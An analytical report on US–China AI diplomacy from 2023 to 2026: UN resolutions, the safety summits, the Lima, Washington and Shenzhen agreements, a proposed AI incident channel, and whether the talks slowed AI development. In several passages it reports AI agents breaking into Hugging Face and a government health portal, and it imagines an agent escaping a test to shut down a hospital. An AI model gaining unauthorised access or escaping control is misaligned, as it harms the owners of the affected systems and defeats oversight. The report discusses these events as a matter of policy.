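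The United States and China have sometimes supported each other's proposals at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors including the United States, according to Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*. Both resolutions are recommendations, so neither country had to change anything at home.

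In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, but every UN member has a say in the panel, which makes it more representative and probably slower.

The Security Council debated AI in September 2025 and heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei a year later. It is the only one of these bodies that can impose obligations on countries. It could enforce an agreement between China and the United States against other countries, but it could not make either of them accept one, because both have a veto.

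In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, to help countries share AI technology and coordinate their rules. Capri thinks China uses international bodies to promote its own standards, open models and companies. That is probably part of the purpose here, as it is when the United States promotes American technology abroad. Many developing countries may join for the technology anyway. The Trump administration is unlikely to join any body that claims to govern AI globally, especially one based in Shanghai.

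### New institutions or trade fairs?

Commentators already disagreed about the summits in the week after Bletchley. Cuéllar's *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) called Bletchley a major diplomatic breakthrough. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the results as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* found the texts thin on detail, but pointed out that the designers of the internet never had a similar discussion about how people might abuse it.

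Cuéllar's view has held up better for institutions than for diplomacy. The British and American institutes still test models, and Bengio's team still publishes. All of this work began in the six months between Bletchley and Seoul, and the Seoul summit also produced the network and the companies' frameworks. The later summits added investment announcements and development projects but nothing comparable on safety.

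Critics who call the later meetings trade fairs have a good case. New Delhi had a huge exhibition hall, and during the summit the Indian conglomerate Reliance announced plans to invest $110 billion in AI and data centres. Abiri blames US–China competition for reducing international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". This explanation fits Vance's speech in Paris, but the Bletchley Declaration was just as toothless, even though the American government supported safety work then. Governments rarely accept binding limits on any subject at a two-day meeting with dozens of participants.

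The summits also faced a trade-off between making specific agreements and including China, which better organisers could not have avoided. The small group of American allies trusted each other enough to agree on testing and a network of institutes, but their agreements left out China, the only country besides the United States with several frontier developers. When China signed, the text was general enough for every government to read it in its own way. For a safety agreement to be specific and include China, the United States and China would first have had to settle its terms between themselves.

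Capri thinks that responsibility for AI safety has passed to "middle powers", such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada. He wants them to build shared testing and common rules themselves, while trying to draw in the United States and China. He points to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The convention mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not regulate how fast anyone may develop AI. Middle powers have some influence, because American and Chinese companies want to sell to their citizens and the EU can attach conditions to sales. But those conditions would not apply to a model that a company or government kept for its own use.

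## Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also discussed AI in two-way talks. Their presidents have met six times since November 2023. Officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024 and another during trade negotiations in September 2026. The two governments have never signed a joint document about AI. Each usually publishes its own account after a meeting, so outsiders have to compare the two to learn what they agreed.

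| Meeting | Result on AI | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI risks | Both governments' accounts |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Both governments' accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
| Busan, October 2025 | No agreement | China's account mentions possible cooperation |
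| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | A Chinese briefing four days after the visit |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' accounts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | An American official's television interview |

### Woodside and Geneva, 2023–2024

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Biden wanted to restore contact between the two countries' militaries, which China had cut back after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Xi agreed, and they also agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Xi wanted relief from American technology controls, which he described as an attempt to contain China's development, but did not get it. One newspaper had predicted a joint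 pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear weapons, but neither government announced one.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department represented the United States. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries. American officials had said beforehand that chip controls were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese delegation raised them. Afterwards the Americans said they had expressed concern about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

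In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Beijing to hold a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, but it never took place under Biden. Neither government gave a full explanation. Some Americans complained that China had sent diplomats who knew little about AI. The approaching American election gave both governments a reason to wait, and Trump took office in January 2025 with little interest in Biden's work on AI safety.

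The main obstacle was probably that the two governments disagreed about what to discuss, which a better-qualified Chinese delegation would not have changed. The Americans wanted to talk about dangerous uses of AI but not about chips, and the Chinese saw little point in talks that left out the chips they could not buy.

### The Lima statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima. According to both governments, the two leaders agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that military AI calls for prudence and responsibility.

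The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment about nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The statement therefore met an American request, but it required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. Xi used the meeting mainly to set out four "red lines" for the incoming Trump administration, including Taiwan and China's right to develop.

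The Lima statement is also narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that detects incoming missiles, estimates an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. Under its wording, a president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning would still be in control even if the computer had supplied every fact behind the decision. Neither government offered a way to check the other's systems. It is still the clearest commitment on AI that the two countries have made to each other, because both put the same wording about a specific decision in writing.

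### Busan and Beijing, 2025–2026

Trump and Xi both wanted a truce in their trade war when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes Chinese promises to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chip companies. China wanted lower tariffs and fewer restrictions on its companies. The Chinese account quoted Xi as naming AI, infectious disease and telephone fraud among promising areas for cooperation, but the presidents announced no talks on AI.

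Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Trump invited Xi to Washington. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). South China Morning Post (2026) described the dialogue's purpose as improving AI governance.

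The Next Web reported that the two governments had not said what the "standard guardrails" mentioned after the talks would cover. The leaders had discussed autonomous weapons and the misuse of AI models only in outline. Officials were considering regular talks but had no schedule, working group or signed text. Trade took up more of the public discussion. Five months after Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, none had reached the approved buyers, and China's rare earth exports were still only about half their level before it restricted them.

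Experts were divided on what would follow. Fudan University's AI governance centre (Fudan University, 2026) saw promising long-term prospects for cooperation and thought the summit had made dialogue on AI more practical. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. The governments followed the May agreement with AI talks within about four months, but they needed another summit to agree on what those talks were for.

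### Two versions of the Washington agreement

The new talks on AI took place within a trade negotiation. Bessent and Chinese officials held the eighth round of their economic talks on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman as saying that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within those economic talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", words that Chinese officials use for many kinds of meeting.

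Moving AI into the trade talks gave the subject to Bessent and his Chinese counterparts, who already met regularly and could speak for their presidents more directly than the officials in Geneva could. But they were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths, so either government could now hold up a safety measure to get something else, or cancel the AI talks when a trade dispute got worse. Economic officials would also need engineers' help to discuss how a model escapes from a test.

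The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted restrictions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while his officials discussed them with China.

Each government published its own list of results at the end of the visit. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

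| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
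| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments' versions are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together and then used different names for the technology. This is good evidence of a real but small agreement. The governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel. They did not say who would take part, how often they would meet or what either country would do differently.

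The Chinese list also included a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The plan did not mention AI, but officers might need a crisis line if an AI accident looked like a military attack.

China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was more guarded, writing that it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China, by contrast, has usually wanted the United Nations to have the main role.

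Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the modest September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He argued that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation (VOA).

### Did China accept the name "super intelligence"?

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, but China's own list used "AI" throughout. In a separate statement, the Chinese foreign ministry said it valued Washington's use of the new term, according to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*. The statement was a polite way to please Trump without adopting his term. Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting two months later still used "AI".

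The difference is harmless while the governments are only exchanging views, because Trump's officials use SI for AI of every kind, but it could matter in an agreement that imposed limits. The usual Chinese translation of "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng*, is also the ordinary term for superintelligence. An American official might think that a limit on SI applied to the hacking agents of 2026, while a Chinese official could argue that it applied only to systems that did not yet exist. The negotiators could avoid this dispute by specifying the capabilities of the systems they wanted to limit.

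### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. An incident channel would let an American official quickly explain what had happened and how to stop the agent, before the Chinese government retaliated. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline connected leaders who knew what their own forces were doing, but a president may not know what a private company's agents are doing.

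Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal rule requiring such reports. California's SB 53 does require them, but companies send them to the state and have days to file most of them. Since November 2025, China has required most companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. The Chinese government might therefore learn of a network attack sooner than the American government, but its rule was not written for a model misbehaving inside a laboratory.

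The governments would then need to decide which incidents are serious enough to warn each other about. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. Before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan.

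The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not Chan's. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal that year. That breach might meet neither threshold because the portal was in a third country, although the same agent could have attacked a Chinese hospital next.

An international convention on nuclear accidents, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a possible model. It requires a country to warn others about an accident that releases radiation across a border and could affect their safety. China and the United States have both joined it. A similar rule for AI would be easy to defend, because each government has a clear interest in hearing about dangers that might reach its own territory. But it would not cover near misses, such as an AI agent that tries to escape and fails, and these may be the most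 useful warnings about losing control of AI.

Governments also have little reason to report near misses voluntarily. In a hypothetical case, a misunderstanding would do a country 10 units of harm, and admitting an accident would do it 1. If there is a 30% chance that the rival will notice the accident and mistake it for an attack, a warning that prevents the mistake avoids 3 units of expected harm, so the government should send it. If the accident happened entirely inside a laboratory, the chance might be 1%. The warning would then avoid only 0.1 units, and the government would probably keep quiet.

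Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. It would be much harder to make the channel work for deliberate attacks, because a government that ordered one would deny it and could even report it as an accident. Criminals are a more promising subject, since each government could ask the other for help to stop them. But Bessent blames Chinese models for attacks on American targets, and Chinese officials may refuse to take responsibility for what other people do with models that anyone can download.

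The warning also has to reach someone who can understand it. Triolo suggests technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious choice. Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The line must also work when relations are bad, because an AI agent could do a great deal of damage while one side waits for an answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in the Chinese government. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

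The last problem is secrecy, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. The other government may not believe a vague warning, but a full record of an agent's behaviour could reveal how a company trains its models. Security teams often handle this by sharing only what a defender needs, such as the internet addresses an attacker is using and the software flaw it has exploited. An American official could send those details without sending the model. But a suspicious Chinese official might still want proof that the attack was an accident, which could require the company's internal records.

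The governments have not publicly settled any of these arrangements. The White House did not define "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what notice each side would give. On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik. He also said he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a useful addition, because testing might prevent some of the incidents the channel is meant to report.

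### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. China wanted to prevent further US technology controls after a new chip rule three days earlier. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needed to stop the "spiral". Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers, according to The Straits Times.

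The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He called this very important, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented it as a major achievement of the trip. But he described the agreement in several ways during the same interview, and they do not mean the same thing:

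| Statement | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments, Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Human control |
| Bessent, Shenzhen | "Any military decisions that SI makes" | Human involvement |
| Bessent, Shenzhen | "Major military actions" | AI must not be autonomous |
| Bessent, Shenzhen | The launch of a "major military operation" | Human involvement |
| Xi, in China's account | AI in general | Human control |

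A rule about any military decision would apply to a drone choosing its next target, but a rule about launching major operations would not, as long as an officer had approved the operation at the start. "Involvement" is also weaker than "control", because a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer recommends it is involved but may not be exercising much judgement.

China's account, as Global Times (2026) reports it, does not mention a military agreement. It says that Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI always remains under human control. A Chinese government committee had used nearly the same words about human control in ethical guidelines in 2021, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in 2023. NDTV reported that the Chinese account also said both countries would cooperate more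 on AI, and noted that the United States had not yet published its own account. VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement.

Trump described the result differently. At the White House on 20 November, he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. He did not say what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. He told a Fox News reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more information about the agreement but received no reply before publication, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

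The day before he promised guardrails, Trump gave a speech in Shenzhen opposing global regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi's. The speech does not necessarily contradict the promise, because Trump could reject global regulation and still want a deal between the two countries.

Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so his account deserves some weight. The two presidents may have made an oral agreement that China chose not to publish. Or Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, and Trump may have agreed that it should apply to the military. Bessent could then have honestly described a general exchange as a firmer agreement than Xi thought he had made. The second explanation is more likely, given the shifting wording and China's silence about the military. At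 Lima, by contrast, both governments published a sentence they had negotiated in advance.

Even if the agreement is real, it may require little of either country. Since 2012, a US Defense Department directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Such a command could comply with most versions of Bessent's rule if officers approved each mission. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

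Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council thinks clear limits are necessary because commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He told VOA there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Military officers from both countries could work through such scenarios together. They might agree on who must approve a missile strike but disagree on whether software may choose among targets a commander has already approved.

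The two governments could confirm the Shenzhen agreement most simply by publishing the same sentence, as they did after Lima. The sentence would need to name the decisions the agreement covers. If China refused, Bessent's claim would look much weaker.

### Did the AI dialogue meet in November?

The presidents discussed AI in November, but there is no public sign that the dialogue met separately that month. On 10 November, Bessent announced that the countries had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". He described its creation and the topics he expected it to cover, but did not report a new round of talks.

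The governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. In September, The Korea Times interpreted the White House's reference to November as meaning the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the two countries barely kept their promise. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left no time to compare safety tests or define what counts as an incident.

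The Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed to set up in May, first met by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The ministry would probably have announced a full round of AI talks too, as it did in September, so the lack of news suggests that there wasn't one. But governments can be more secretive about security matters than about farm products, so officials may have met privately.

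Experts had expected little from a November round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Others thought that an exchange of information about recent incidents would be enough to show that the governments were serious. Such an exchange needs no treaty and no concession on chips, so it is a bad sign for harder negotiations if the governments missed their own deadline for it.

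The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw the event largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. It has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress there is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the whole group. They will have other urgent business, because their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

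### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial dialogues continued when official talks stopped. Since 2019, Brookings and Beijing's Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the early meetings. In December 2020 they wrote that participants had discussed human control over AI weapons and the targets such weapons should never attack.

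The Lima statement four years later addressed a similar concern, but that does not prove the experts inspired it. The American government had already made the same commitment with Britain and France, and it asked China directly to do the same. The dialogue may still have helped by giving Chinese experts time to consider the idea before their government had to respond. The dialogue's participants have also worked on a glossary of AI terms, which could prevent misunderstandings like the one over *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

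The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval". Ten weeks later, ministers at the Seoul summit described the danger of AI copying itself without "explicit human approval or permission" in their statement.

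That is the closest match between the scientists' words and an official text, and the timing makes some influence plausible. But other researchers had been testing whether models could copy themselves since at least 2023, so the ministers could have taken the idea from elsewhere. China also did not sign the Seoul statement, so the match is better evidence that the scientists influenced Western governments than that they helped bring the United States and China together.

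In Venice in September 2024, the same group called for countries to set up AI safety authorities that would cooperate on emergency plans and incident reporting. The two governments announced their incident channel two years later. The Hugging Face attack, two months before the announcement, is a more obvious cause than the scientists' proposal. It gave officials a concrete example of the danger, as the Cuban missile crisis did before the hotline was set up.

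Some of the Chinese scientists have access to senior leaders. Xi sent Yao a public letter in June 2024, though it was about his teaching and research, not AI safety. Xi's phrase about human control did not originate with the group, because the Chinese government was using it two years before the scientists first met. Officials' private notes may eventually show who persuaded whom. Until then, the best test will be any definition of an "AI incident" that the two governments publish. If they adopt a distinctive definition that unofficial experts had already worked out together, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than a shared belief that humans should stay in control.

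## Whether diplomacy changed the pace of development

None of the summits or US–China talks set a limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. They could still have slowed development indirectly, because a government that feels less threatened has less reason to hurry its companies and armed forces. If they did, there should be signs in the best models' test scores, the time between new models, spending on data centres, American chip restrictions or military AI programmes. Governments can change chip rules and military plans within weeks, but spending and test scores would respond later because companies plan data centres a year or more ahead.

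### Test scores and spending

GPT-4 held the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with 125.8 points, during the Bletchley and Woodside meetings of November 2023. OpenAI's o1 raised the record to 142.3 less than three weeks after the Lima meeting of November 2024 and still held it during the Paris summit in February 2025. By the Washington meeting of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had raised it to 167.

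Epoch estimates that the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came five months after the Bletchley summit and a month before the Geneva and Seoul meetings. If Bletchley had greatly slowed the leading developers, progress should have slowed over the next year, but its pace nearly doubled.

Models trained to reason at length before answering are a likelier cause of the acceleration than the Bletchley summit. OpenAI first released such models in September 2024, a few months after the April turning point. But April is only the date at which two straight lines fit the scores best, and the real change may have been more gradual. Investors had also been putting large sums into AI since the release of ChatGPT, a year before the summit.

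A small slowdown would also go undetected in the index. If talks had reduced progress by a tenth, from 15 points a year to 13.5, the record score after one year would be only 1.5 points lower, and Epoch's margin of error for a single model can be about 3 points in either direction. The scores do rule out a large slowdown, such as a halving of the pace, which would have lowered the record by 7.5 points after one year.

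Spending on data centres grew faster each year. The figures below cover all capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. That includes some warehouses and offices, but data centres account for most of the recent growth.

| Year | Capital spending | Increase | Meetings that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $150 billion | | Bletchley, Woodside |
| 2024 | About $245 billion | 63% | Geneva, Seoul, Lima |
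| 2025 | About $410 billion | 67% | Paris, Busan |
| 2026 | About $725 billion planned | 77% | New Delhi, Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen |

The 2026 figure comes from plans the companies had announced by the spring, so it is weak evidence about the effect of that year's later meetings. But Alphabet and Amazon raised their plans again in July, two months after Trump and Xi met in Beijing.

### New models and chip rules

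No developer seems to have held back a model because of a meeting, and the US government often tightened its chip rules shortly before or after one:

| Meeting | Model released or announced nearby | American chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, four days later | Tightened two weeks earlier |
| Geneva, May 2024 | GPT-4o, the day before | Some licences to supply Huawei revoked a week earlier |
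| Lima, November 2024 | A preview of DeepSeek's R1, four days later | Tightened 16 days later |
| Paris, February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3, six days later | Worldwide rule issued four weeks earlier, never enforced |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, under four weeks later | H200 sales approved five months earlier |
| Washington, September 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, five days later | Tightened seven weeks later |

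Developers now release models so often that almost any date is close to a release. How long each model stays on top is a better measure than release dates. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The race among the leading developers therefore became closer during the talks.

Chip rules are the only indicator that diplomacy clearly changed, but not in a way that would slow the race. After the Busan truce of October 2025, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule and then approved sales of Nvidia's H200, giving China a chance to buy more computing power. If the chips had arrived, Chinese developers could have moved faster. Looser chip rules can therefore be a sign of both better relations and a faster race.

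### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Military programmes should be a more direct test, because presidents control them and companies do not. In January 2026 a strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, called the military's shift to AI "a race" and ordered an "AI-first" force. The main steps towards a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons then fell on both sides of the summits:

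| Date in 2026 | Step | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Hegseth tells Congress that an autonomous warfare command is coming | Two weeks before Beijing |
| 29 June | He puts nearly all drone programmes under one office | Six weeks after Beijing |
| 30 September | He announces the Autonomous Warfare Command | Five days after Washington |
| 19 October | The project's leaders explain how they will choose weapons | A month before Shenzhen |

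On 30 September Hegseth told troops at a Marine base in Virginia that "we are announcing the creation of Autonomous Warfare Command" (The National, *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones*, 2026). The command does not exist yet. In a memorandum the same day, Hegseth told officials to prepare a way to establish it by 1 October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon's own summary gives the same date (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). The president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law.

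The announcement came five days after Xi's visit, but it was probably not a reply to the visit, because plans for such a command were already under way. Nor does the timing prove that the visit achieved nothing. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that Hegseth told a House committee in April to expect such a command, though he then had in mind a smaller one within an existing command. In early June, a Senate committee advanced its own plan for a four-star robotics command, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America, had also set up a separate body with the same name in April, as its *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced.

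Hegseth's stated reasons were not mainly about China either. He said the pace of war was "changing faster than the process to support it" and pointed to Ukraine's success in adapting its drones quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The United States was also seven months into a war with Iran, whose cheap drones had killed American troops, as Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* notes. Both wars showed what drones can do, so the Pentagon would probably have wanted this command even if relations with China had been excellent. China is surely part of the planning, though. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that commanders in the Pacific may need a different mix of weapons from those in Europe, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition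 Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 fiscal year, about 240 times the $226 million of the year before. Its requests for all drone and counter-drone work total about $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts. Congress can cut these requests, and some of the increase may be money that other offices would otherwise have spent, because the group's job includes bringing scattered drone programmes together. Much of the money would also buy aircraft and boats, which a slowdown in frontier AI would hardly affect.

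Software that helps commanders choose targets is closer to what Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen. The Pentagon has started Agent Network, a project that uses AI agents to manage battles and targeting, and its partners include the command responsible for the Pacific (Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as a weapon in its own right, because it can select a target and decide when to strike. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If the update requires a person to approve every major operation the software plans, the Shenzhen understanding may have had some effect. But American senators also want such rules. In June Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgement in AI-assisted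 warfare, but they had not passed by November, as Frudd reports.

All of this evidence concerns the United States. China's published defence budget has no separate figure for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but a single old estimate can't show whether spending changed after a summit. The Pentagon's expansion doesn't show that China is expanding too, and even if the Pentagon had made cuts, that alone would not have shown that the race had slowed.

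### Did the talks cause the training pauses?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the only clear case of a leading developer slowing down. The first followed the Hugging Face attack in July, two months after the Beijing summit and two months before the Washington one. The second began after another incident on 20 September and lasted 11 days, so it was under way when Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September.

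This overlap is probably a coincidence. OpenAI said it paused because of the incidents and its models' hacking ability, and the second incident happened three days before Xi arrived. If the two governments had arranged the pauses, Chinese developers should have stopped similar work at about the same time, but there is no public sign that any did. Z.ai did delay its models that autumn, but reportedly because it was short of chips. Trump had also rejected a slowdown a week before the second pause, so OpenAI is unlikely to have been following his lead.

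AI development may have influenced diplomacy instead. The governments had agreed in May to talk about AI, but they announced a channel for AI incidents only after American AI agents had broken into a real company's systems.

A real slowdown might barely appear in the statistics. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At 15 points a year, stopping the whole industry for that long would hold Epoch's index back by only about one point. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra between the pauses and set a new record, so the slowdown would not be visible from the index alone.

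### What officials and experts claim for the talks

American officials do not claim to be slowing the race. In November Bessent told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters. He said requiring a human decision before a major military operation had "nothing to do with competition", according to Frudd. Ten days earlier he had said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

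Diplomacy should be judged by whether it makes the two governments less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. By Bessent's standard, a rise in AI models' test scores does not mean it has failed. The governments have announced a channel to prevent such mistakes, but nobody outside them knows whether it works or whether they have used it.

Outside experts also had modest expectations. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, thought the September result might be close to the most that relations allow, but said dialogue could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. None of the experts VOA interviewed credited the talks with slowing AI development. Security experts in both countries have called for stronger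 measures, including guardrails on AI in military systems and nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

McGuire may be right about how much was possible, but his claim is hard to test because neither government has publicly offered the other a specific limit on frontier AI. The constraint was also partly Trump's choice, since he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If he had wanted a limit and proposed one, Xi might have refused, or might have agreed to more than McGuire thought possible.

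### How long should a channel take to work?

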